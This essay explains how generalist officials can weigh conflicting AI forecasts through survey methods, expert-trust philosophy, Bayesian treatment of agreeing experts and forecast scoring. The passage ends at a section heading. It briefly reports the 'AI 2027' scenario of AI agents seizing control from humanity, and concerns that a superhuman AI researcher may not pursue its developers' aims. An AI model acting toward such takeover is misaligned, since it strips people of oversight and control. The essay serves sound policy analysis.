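# How non-specialist officials can weigh conflicting forecasts of AI risk and impact

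## What forecasts do officials have to weigh, and why do they conflict?

When governments set budgets, write laws and plan for emergencies, they draw on forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and how it will affect society. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A labour forecast is a prediction of AI's effect on employment, wages, productivity or growth. A catastrophic-risk estimate is a judgement of how likely AI is to cause mass death, extinction or lasting loss of human control. Most of the people who must act on these forecasts are generalist officials, meaning ministers, legislators, civil servants and staff who make decisions about AI without training in the field. The specialists they consult disagree, and their predicted dates sometimes differ by decades.

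### Three briefs on one desk

In December 2026, a hypothetical finance ministry official, a lawyer by training, has until the end of January to advise on how to divide a fixed AI budget between a team that tests AI models, retraining for workers, and preparation for emergencies. She has one brief for each.

The capability brief draws on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would prefer a research staff made up only of AI to the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A colleague then sends her the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a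 survey from April and May. The median expert surveyed expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past predictions, expect it in 2047.

Her jobs brief comes from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines many individual forecasts. It shows US employment up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss a "striking divergence" between these figures and the US government's own projections, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. (Turan runs Metaculus, so this account is not independent.) Economists also disagree about AI's effect so far. Metaculus notes that researchers at Stanford believe AI has already affected early-career work, while the Budget Lab at Yale does not yet see a strong signal.

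The brief on catastrophic risk is based on *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2030 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08% and 2%. In contrast, Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, and they call for an industry-wide pause. More discussion among specialists might not resolve this disagreement. In a review for the US research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed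 substantially after months of structured deliberation.

### What the numbers mean

A probability expresses how strongly a forecaster expects an event. The outcome of a one-time event can't prove a 10% forecast right or wrong, but one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires a long list of predictions whose dates have passed, and Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting lacks one.

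The survey's date of 2050 is a median of the experts' own medians. Each expert gave a year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, and the institute put those years in order and reported the middle one. The range around 2050 is wide, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Those dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. A conditional forecast is a prediction of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts an ordinary forecast of whether the Democrats will win an election with a conditional one of how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash.

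The official can remove the condition by multiplying, which gives a chance of AGI of roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and roughly 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039. These are approximations because medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" and "experts see a one-in-five chance of AGI within thirteen years" are both fair readings of the same survey, but they would probably lead a budget committee to different decisions.

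The risk figures need the same care, because they depend on the capability forecast. If we assume for simplicity that AI progress by 2030 will be either rapid or slow, and *p* is the chance that it will be rapid, then the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is *p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 2%. An official who sets *p* at 20% gets 3.6%, and one who sets it at 80% gets 8.4%. The formula does not show that speed alone causes the difference, since a world of rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways, and the institute says only that its scenarios "partially" identify the added risk.

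Lifland and colleagues' forecast is also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Governments could cause one, so what the official wants to predict depends partly on what officials do.

### Who makes the forecasts

The companies that build AI can see their unreleased models and internal records. Sarma and colleagues judge that productivity figures and similar records are the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but the companies keep them private. The firms that invest most also often predict the fastest progress. Their spending and their forecasts support each other, so an official should not count them as two independent signs of fast progress.

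Academics run controlled trials, analyse employment records and survey large numbers of researchers, using methods that others can inspect. These methods take time, so the findings can lag behind events. For example, an October 2025 version of a paper by Sarma and colleagues cites Humlum and Vestergaard's work on the Danish labour market, which found minimal effects from AI through early 2024.

Forecasting institutes can measure how much experts disagree and how their views change over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer questions every month. When the institute repeated a question after nine months, it could compare the same people's answers. But it has no inside information about AI companies beyond what panellists happen to know.

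Think tanks such as RAND and smaller groups such as the AI Futures Project can trace how computing power affects research speed and, in turn, policy, which surveys of separate questions do badly. But their forecasts depend on the assumptions of a few people. Government statistical agencies hold employment data on hundreds of occupations but have no special insight into what next year's models will do. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute test models directly, and some officials have access to classified assessments.

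### Four sources of disagreement

Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. Differences of definition, which they treat separately, are a fourth source of disagreement.

Forecasts can conflict because they define the outcome differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions rather than from settled views about the future. Risk estimates are just as sensitive to definitions, so a headline about "major harm from AI" could refer to very different probabilities. One group of experts gave a 5% chance, if progress is rapid, of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. The same group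 gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

Many disputes of this sort come from mixing up three stages that Sarma and colleagues separate:

- **Capability:** a system with a given ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** people use that ability in widely available products or in their work.
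- **Societal transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become large enough to measure.

Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast how it will change the economy, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour effect until 2045 may both be right. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The effects of AI may come faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a product is much easier than reorganising a firm around it. AI can also be dangerous before firms reorganise. A system that can help with a cyberattack matters for an official's emergency budget before it has any visible effect on employment.

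Forecasters sometimes disagree about what is already true. The largest influence on Lifland and colleagues' new forecast was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Someone who thinks the true figure is close to 1.3 has a reason to expect later dates, and nobody outside Anthropic can fully determine what it is.

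People who accept the same facts may still disagree about what will follow from them. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can complete at a set success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report strong disagreement about the extent to which this trend will be faster than exponential, which they say can lead to "vastly different predictions".

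A made-up case shows why forecasts can conflict. Suppose an AI system can manage three-hour tasks today, and the length of task it can manage doubles every seven months. After six doublings, or 42 months, it can manage 192-hour tasks, which is more than a month of full-time work. If the first doubling still takes seven months but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the same six doublings take about 26 months, and all later doublings, however many there are, happen within 35 months of the start. Two forecasters who agree on the starting point and the first doubling could therefore differ by about 16 months on when the system reaches 192-hour tasks, and by more for longer tasks.

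People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do, because they hold different values. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. The risk brief gives a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so that is about eight million expected deaths. One official may think this justifies halting an industry, while another may prefer to put the money into hospitals, where the benefit is nearly certain. A person could support a pause without believing that catastrophe is likely, so the official with three briefs should be careful about reading the call for a pause in her file as a forecast.

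### The disagreement that remains

Sarma and colleagues conclude that clearer definitions and shared data do not remove the conflict. Experts who have similar training and study the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. This conclusion is a judgement from a literature review, not the result of a controlled test, and large language models drafted most of the review's text, which RAND staff checked and revised. Murphy and colleagues' figures point the same way. In their panel, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other half. An official who consults only one expert, even a candid one who gives a wide range, would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

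Different definitions explain little of the conflict over capability. Lifland and colleagues set the higher bar for performance, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, yet they give the earlier dates. The survey's bar is a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, though it adds requirements that could delay the date: the system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and convince most of the panel. New information explains some of the gap, because the survey closed months before METR's estimate. But the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project had already given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That comparison is loose, since such a system is not the same as AGI. Still, most of the gap seems to come from different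 models of how AI progress works.

Sarma and colleagues trace such differences to three cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's mind about the larger dispute. These are whether current methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, how fast AGI-level systems would change the economy, and how quickly capabilities would grow once AI does much of the research. A forecaster can expect very fast progress in the laboratory and very slow change outside it, so their view on one subject is a poor guide to their view on another.

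### Why officials can neither check the forecasts nor do without them

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that officials face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". They write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, and they do not pick one of these futures for officials to plan around.

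The official cannot resolve the dilemma by checking the forecasts herself. Much of the evidence is private. Published test results do not settle the matter, because a model's performance before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Most of the dates in her briefs fall long after her January deadline. A year of technical study would help her follow the arguments, but it probably would not let her settle them, since people who have spent their careers on them still disagree.

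The official could ask an AI for a forecast. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Researchers still have to find out how far this success extends to other kinds of question, including conditional ones. Her budget depends mostly on conditional questions, such as what happens to jobs if progress is rapid, or to risk if the testing team gets more money.

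She cannot ignore the forecasts either. If she gives nothing to retraining, she is assuming that AI will displace few workers soon, or that retraining would not help them. If she delays money for testing until there is proof of danger, she is assuming that proof will come early enough to be useful. If she keeps last year's split, she is relying on a forecast that nobody has had to defend, that next year will resemble last year.

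## Can someone without expertise tell which expert to trust?

An official who cannot check a forecast can still try to judge the person who made it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a novice faced with two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. She has no opinion of her own on the subject, or none that she trusts, and must decide before she could learn enough to form one. Goldman thinks she can sometimes have good reasons to believe one expert over the other, although another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a lay person's trust in an expert is at least partly blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could supply such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals of their standing, their interests and biases, and their past record.

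### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, claims whose truth only specialists can check. But an official can still watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman admits that speed and polish are poor signs, since a well-coached witness has both. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Neil Levy goes further. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating.

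Degrees, posts and prizes show that established people in a field accept someone's training and methods, so officials cannot use them to detect a mistake that the whole field shares. In long-running disputes, people on both sides also tend to have such credentials. Levy points out that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

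An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay to study drugs that already look promising. Checking interests is less useful when both experts have something to gain, as when one works for a company that sells AI and the other for a charity that raises money by warning about it. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because everyone the official might ask has it too.

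Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence for deciding whom to trust. A claim that only experts can assess now may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that they know something she does not, even if she doesn't understand their methods. People with proven records can then vouch for others. This is hard to apply to AI because most of the forecasts an official cares about can't be checked yet.

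### How much do ten agreeing experts add?

Goldman mainly argues that counting how many other experts agree with an expert can be badly misleading, even though it looks like the easiest evidence to use because anyone can do it. Some invented figures show how misleading the count can be.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI able to do most clerical work will be on sale by 2030. Suppose also that each expert is only slightly reliable, with a 60% chance of endorsing this claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. To update on an endorsement using Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so one endorsement moves her odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or a probability of 60%.

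When a second expert, Y, agrees with the first, X, the combined ratio is:

(P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)) × (P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false))

If Y judges independently, the second fraction is another 1.5. If Y copies X, Y will endorse whatever X endorses, true or false, so the second fraction is 1 / 1 and changes nothing. Even if Y follows X only 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Y adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right.

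| Who endorses the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ten experts, each judging independently | about 58 | 98% |
| Ten experts, nine of whom copy the first | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ten experts, nine of whom follow the first 90% of the time if the claim is true and 85% if it is false | about 2.5 | 72% |

The last row assumes that the nine do not also influence one another. A minority can outweigh a majority in the same way. If three independent experts reject the claim and ten endorse it, but nine of those ten are copying the tenth, the official should put the probability that the claim is true at about 31%.

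Signatures on open letters about AI are far from independent judgements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. People who sign such letters can often see who has already signed, and many of them learned the arguments from the same few authors. The count also leaves out people who read the letter and declined to sign. A thousand signatures might therefore provide no more evidence than a handful of separate judgements. A signature is stronger evidence if the signer reached the view through separate research, or examined the original argument, looked for objections its author had missed, and still agreed.

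Sceptics' articles can also share a single source. If five articles argue that AI is not affecting jobs and all five rely on the Danish labour market study, the official has evidence from only one study, whose findings five people accept.

Experts' judgments can also be dependent when no one copies anyone else. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines that one person sexes chickens by watching their heads move and that millions of people do it by watching them strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When the methods disagree about a chicken, the millions should count for no more than the one person, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree. Forecasters who extend the same trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete are in a similar position, though each must still judge whether the trend will last.

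In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) rejects Goldman's general principle that an opinion based entirely on someone else's adds no evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a cold day. If sensible people who know her record believe her, their belief is some evidence for the prediction, because they may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves.

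This seems right, but it does not justify relying on the head count. The followers provide evidence about the leader. If nine careful people persuaded the official that the first expert would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, her probability would rise from 60% to 80%. It could not reach 98% that way, however many followers there were, because the leader's own reliability limits how much their agreement can support the claim.

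In practice the official will not know the figures to put in the table. Levy argues that she cannot even estimate them without expertise, because scientists constantly depend on one another and usually should. A biologist, for example, takes much of evolutionary theory on trust, and nobody thinks less of her work for it. An outsider can spot five articles that cite one study but cannot easily tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour.

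### What does Anderson's test yield without a consensus?

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust, by asking about four things:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people on a ladder of eight rungs. Lay people are at the bottom, scientists from other fields are in the middle, and active researchers and recognised leaders in the field are at the top.
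- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest, past misconduct, cherry-picked data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents all count against a person.
- **Responsiveness to evidence.** Trustworthy experts share their data, submit their work to peer review and answer their critics.
- **Consensus.** Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies show whether the trustworthy experts agree.

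Anderson's example of unresponsiveness is a person who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist. Anderson needed only a simple web search to apply her test to climate change. It led to a survey of research papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it.

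The test of responsiveness still works for AI forecasts. The official can send each forecaster the best published criticism of their forecast and ask for a written reply. Silence would count against the forecaster, but a reply would not show that they are right. As Anderson notes, the denier could have said that two of the fossils were reptiles, which sounds like a reasonable answer but is false.

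The other tests give conflicting results. Many of the people with the most direct knowledge of advanced AI work for companies that gain from optimistic forecasts, so they do well on expertise but badly on honesty. Anderson also counts it against experts if they go to the press before making their case to their peers. Much AI forecasting appears first on websites because the field moves faster than journals can publish. An official who applied this rule strictly would exclude some of the newest evidence along with the claims of cranks.

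Anderson writes that until there is a consensus, "the best course for laypersons is to suspend judgment". The official can suspend judgement about who is right, but she still has to divide the budget in January. The advice rules out planning as if one camp's date were settled, but she can still rely on narrower points that the camps share, such as how quickly AI capabilities have changed so far.

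### When only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen doubts that a novice can always find a way to judge who is an expert. He calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test they can use to tell good work from bad, and the field has no link to another field where they do have one. Particle physics is not an island. Most people could not tell a good paper on it from nonsense, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. He thinks morality and art are the most likely islands, and he suspects that macroeconomics may be one. He also describes near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are slow or obscure, as in high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

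On what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, people have to choose advisers using the same judgement they want the advice to correct. Someone who starts out wrong will tend to pick advisers who are wrong in the same way, and their agreement will make her more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap diligent, honest people. It also prevents what he calls a public license, a way of identifying experts that all sides accept. For example, libertarians and progressives might agree on who counts as an economist but still trust different economists.

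Non-specialists can judge skill at building AI, since anyone can see whether a chatbot works. Skill at forecasting AI is harder for them to judge. A person can be excellent at building models and poor at predicting when they will transform an economy, and a working chatbot is evidence only of skill at building. Outsiders can check forecasts for next year fairly soon, but they have almost no way to test an estimate of extinction risk by 2100, so Nguyen's objection is strongest there.

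Nguyen's own partial reply is that only a complete novice is helpless, and people who know a little can recognise someone who knows more. He imagines an adviser who keeps raising arguments that he had missed and that he accepts after thinking them through. He can reasonably conclude that this adviser is the better judge, even though he is relying on his own judgement to do so.

Most officials have some expertise in a relevant subject. An official who has spent ten years watching government departments buy software can tell whether a forecaster has thought seriously about how long adoption takes. If the forecaster is good on that subject, the official has some reason to listen to their other views, but skill on one part of the subject may not carry over to another.

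### Which field is expert on AI's effects?

Computer scientists, economists and forecasters all claim to know what AI will do to society. Anderson's ladder ranks people within a field, but it gives no way to weigh expertise in one field against expertise in another. A prize-winning machine learning researcher ranks at the top on how to train a model, but somewhere in the middle, as a scientist from another field, on how employers respond to cheaper software. The reverse is true of a labour economist. Superforecasters have shown skill at predicting events, mostly a year or two ahead, rather than deep knowledge of either subject.

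Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts settle questions in a field outside their own. Levy's example is the dispute over COVID lockdowns, in which economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring indirect harms to health. Neither field could settle the matter. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Levy adds that a novice who decides which expert is trespassing must judge where the boundaries between fields lie, which also takes expertise.

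Officials without expertise probably can't tell which expert to trust in the hard cases, but they can make the problem smaller by splitting a forecast into separate claims about capability, deployment and effects on society. If the forecast is that AI will replace a third of a country's clerical workers by 2032, computer scientists are best placed to judge whether AI will be able to do the work, and economists know more about whether employers will adopt it and how that would affect society. Forecasters have practice in combining uncertain claims like these into a single probability. Officials can ask each expert which of the claims their research covers, and give less weight to their views on the others.

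Some disagreements don't belong to a single field, however an official divides the question. A computer scientist may argue that sufficiently advanced AI will reorganise firms by itself, so the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide. An economist may reply that regulation, contracts and habit will slow AI down as well. Their credentials don't settle this, because nobody has studied an economy with such systems in it. Surveys don't settle it either, because the "median expert" depends partly on which fields the organisers invite.

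### What can an official check alone?

In a few days, the official with three briefs could usefully look up what each forecaster has researched and who pays them, trace the main claims back to see how many separate sources there are, and send out the critics' objections. Before choosing advisers, she could also write down her own hunch about AI and include at least one adviser who disagrees with it. That would make it harder to enter one of Nguyen's echo chambers without noticing, though it would not free her from one she was already in.

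These checks are better at removing bad sources than at choosing between good ones. Levy thinks this is true of all such criteria. He argues that people on both sides of a dispute already use them, and that each side respects credentials from institutions it already trusts. But his argument is mainly about a lone novice with public information, and a government can obtain evidence that a novice cannot. It can score forecasters over many years, require advisers to disclose their interests, and question experts before they see one another's answers, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. It may also be able to see company records that outsiders cannot.

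Only an institution could come close to a public license, by getting rival camps to agree on how to select a panel before anyone knows what it will conclude. Nguyen warns that people who accept the same panel may still disagree about which members to believe. If the panel published its members' disagreements and their reasons, people could at least see what they are choosing between. The official doesn't have time to set up such a panel before January, so for this budget she will have to use existing panels and surveys and find out how they chose their experts.

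## How should an official read forecasts of what AI will be able to do?

The two capability briefs on the official's desk use different methods. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for dates and reported the middle answers, while the AI Futures Project modelled how much AI speeds up AI research and then applied its own judgement. Although she can't check either date, she can follow the steps that produced it and see where a different choice would have changed the date.

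### Where the dates come from

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. Each person supplies three pairs of year and probability. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points, combines the curves, and finds the year at which the combined curve passes 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the combining call for judgement, so two analysts could get different dates from the same answers.

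Forecasting platforms and prediction markets take predictions from a much wider public. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. On a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Each question has a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Forecasters are predicting whether that rule will be met, and it may be narrower than the question's headline.

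With a compute model, a forecaster estimates the computing power needed to train a given system, projects how fast developers' computing power will grow, and finds the year when they will have enough. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of a range that Sarma and colleagues cite. Developers will reach human-level AI in about 4.6 years if it needs 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest run, and in about 9.2 years if it needs a million times. Researchers can measure the growth rate, but the amount of computing power needed is largely a guess.

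Other forecasters extend a measured trend. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This "time horizon" depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In December 2025 METR put one model's 50% horizon at nearly five hours, but in April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one scale.

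The difficulty in extending a trend is deciding which period's rate to use. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often assumed a rate between the old one and the new one, and progress turned out to be faster than he forecast.

A scenario is a story that its author writes year by year. The best known is *AI 2027*, in which AI agents take over AI research and become powerful enough to seize control from humanity. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo explains that he starts from the present, writes his best guess at the coming year, then treats that guess as fact and writes the next. He admits that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims,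 but finds the exercise useful because writing out each step can show whether an outcome is coherent, however outlandish or plausible it first seems. *AI 2027* follows the path its authors considered most likely, which ran ahead of their median (50%) date, so readers who took 2027 as that date misread the title.

### How much the wording matters

The researcher surveys cover two milestones that sound alike. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and full automation should not come later. Yet the 2023 survey's date for full automation is 69 years later, which is hard to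 explain.

Sarma and colleagues take full automation to mean that machines are deployed in the economy as well as capable of the work. The definition given to respondents requires only that someone could build the machines, though respondents may have pictured firms replacing their staff. Sarma and colleagues note that even within one definition, the framing of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. That is about as much as the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

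The Forecasting Research Institute had a related problem with its monthly panel, LEAP. In one question, it asked members to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress. The first version of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers as plain probabilities, but someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid has not given rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute revised the text after readers objected.

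The 2023 dates are still quoted, but they are outdated. The latest published survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, and even its answers date from 2024. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved maths problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Anyone who quotes a survey should therefore give the date of the answers, not the date of publication.

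### Why a few results cannot rank two forecasters

A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a cautious forecaster and a bold one each predict three events for the coming year.

| Event | Cautious forecast | Bold forecast | Outcome | Cautious squared gap | Bold squared gap |
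|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a hard coding test | 40% | 80% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| AI can manage six-hour tasks | 60% | 90% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Half of law firms use AI agents | 20% | 60% | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Brier score (average) | | | | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The bold forecaster wins. But if the system that manages six-hour tasks had come out a week after the deadline, the cautious forecaster would have scored 0.25 and the bold one 0.40.

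The worse forecaster can also score better by luck. Suppose the cautious forecaster's probabilities were exactly right and the three events were independent. The bold forecaster would still get the better score about 34% of the time. Over 30 such questions, that would fall to about 1%. But questions about AI are seldom independent. One strong new model can break the record on every benchmark in the same month, and then an official may learn little more from 30 questions than from three.

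### What the scored forecasts show

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of these were about AI. Three concerned benchmark scores, and the fourth concerned a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the four results a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, they had given 2.3% and 8.6%. Scored as yes-or-no questions, the four give Brier scores of roughly 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than always answering 50%.

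These forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were easy for the algorithm because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

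So far, these scores don't help an official decide whether to believe the forecasters who are worried about catastrophe or those who aren't. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100, and none were statistically significant. Only a few of the questions concerned AI, so a link could still appear when the next group of questions comes due in 2030.

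LEAP's forecasters have made similar errors over much shorter periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert, asked in late 2025, expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was too low, but the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three.

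In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the May result, it would pass eight hours early in 2027. The panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but an official should ask what they were.

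A more enthusiastic set of forecasters came closer to the actual results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most respondents came from the newsletter and social media audience of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
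|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

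The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because a new OpenAI model raised the score to 24% while the survey was still open. The crowd did worse on events outside the laboratory. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and the company did raise it.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. A person can predict these scores well and still think they reveal little about real work, as some forecasters with late dates do. Epoch AI raises the same concern about one test of AI research skill, whose tidy problems with quick feedback are unlike research on millions of lines of code. An official therefore shouldn't treat a year of accurate benchmark forecasts as evidence that high-level machine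 intelligence will arrive in the 2030s.

### Were the company leaders closest?

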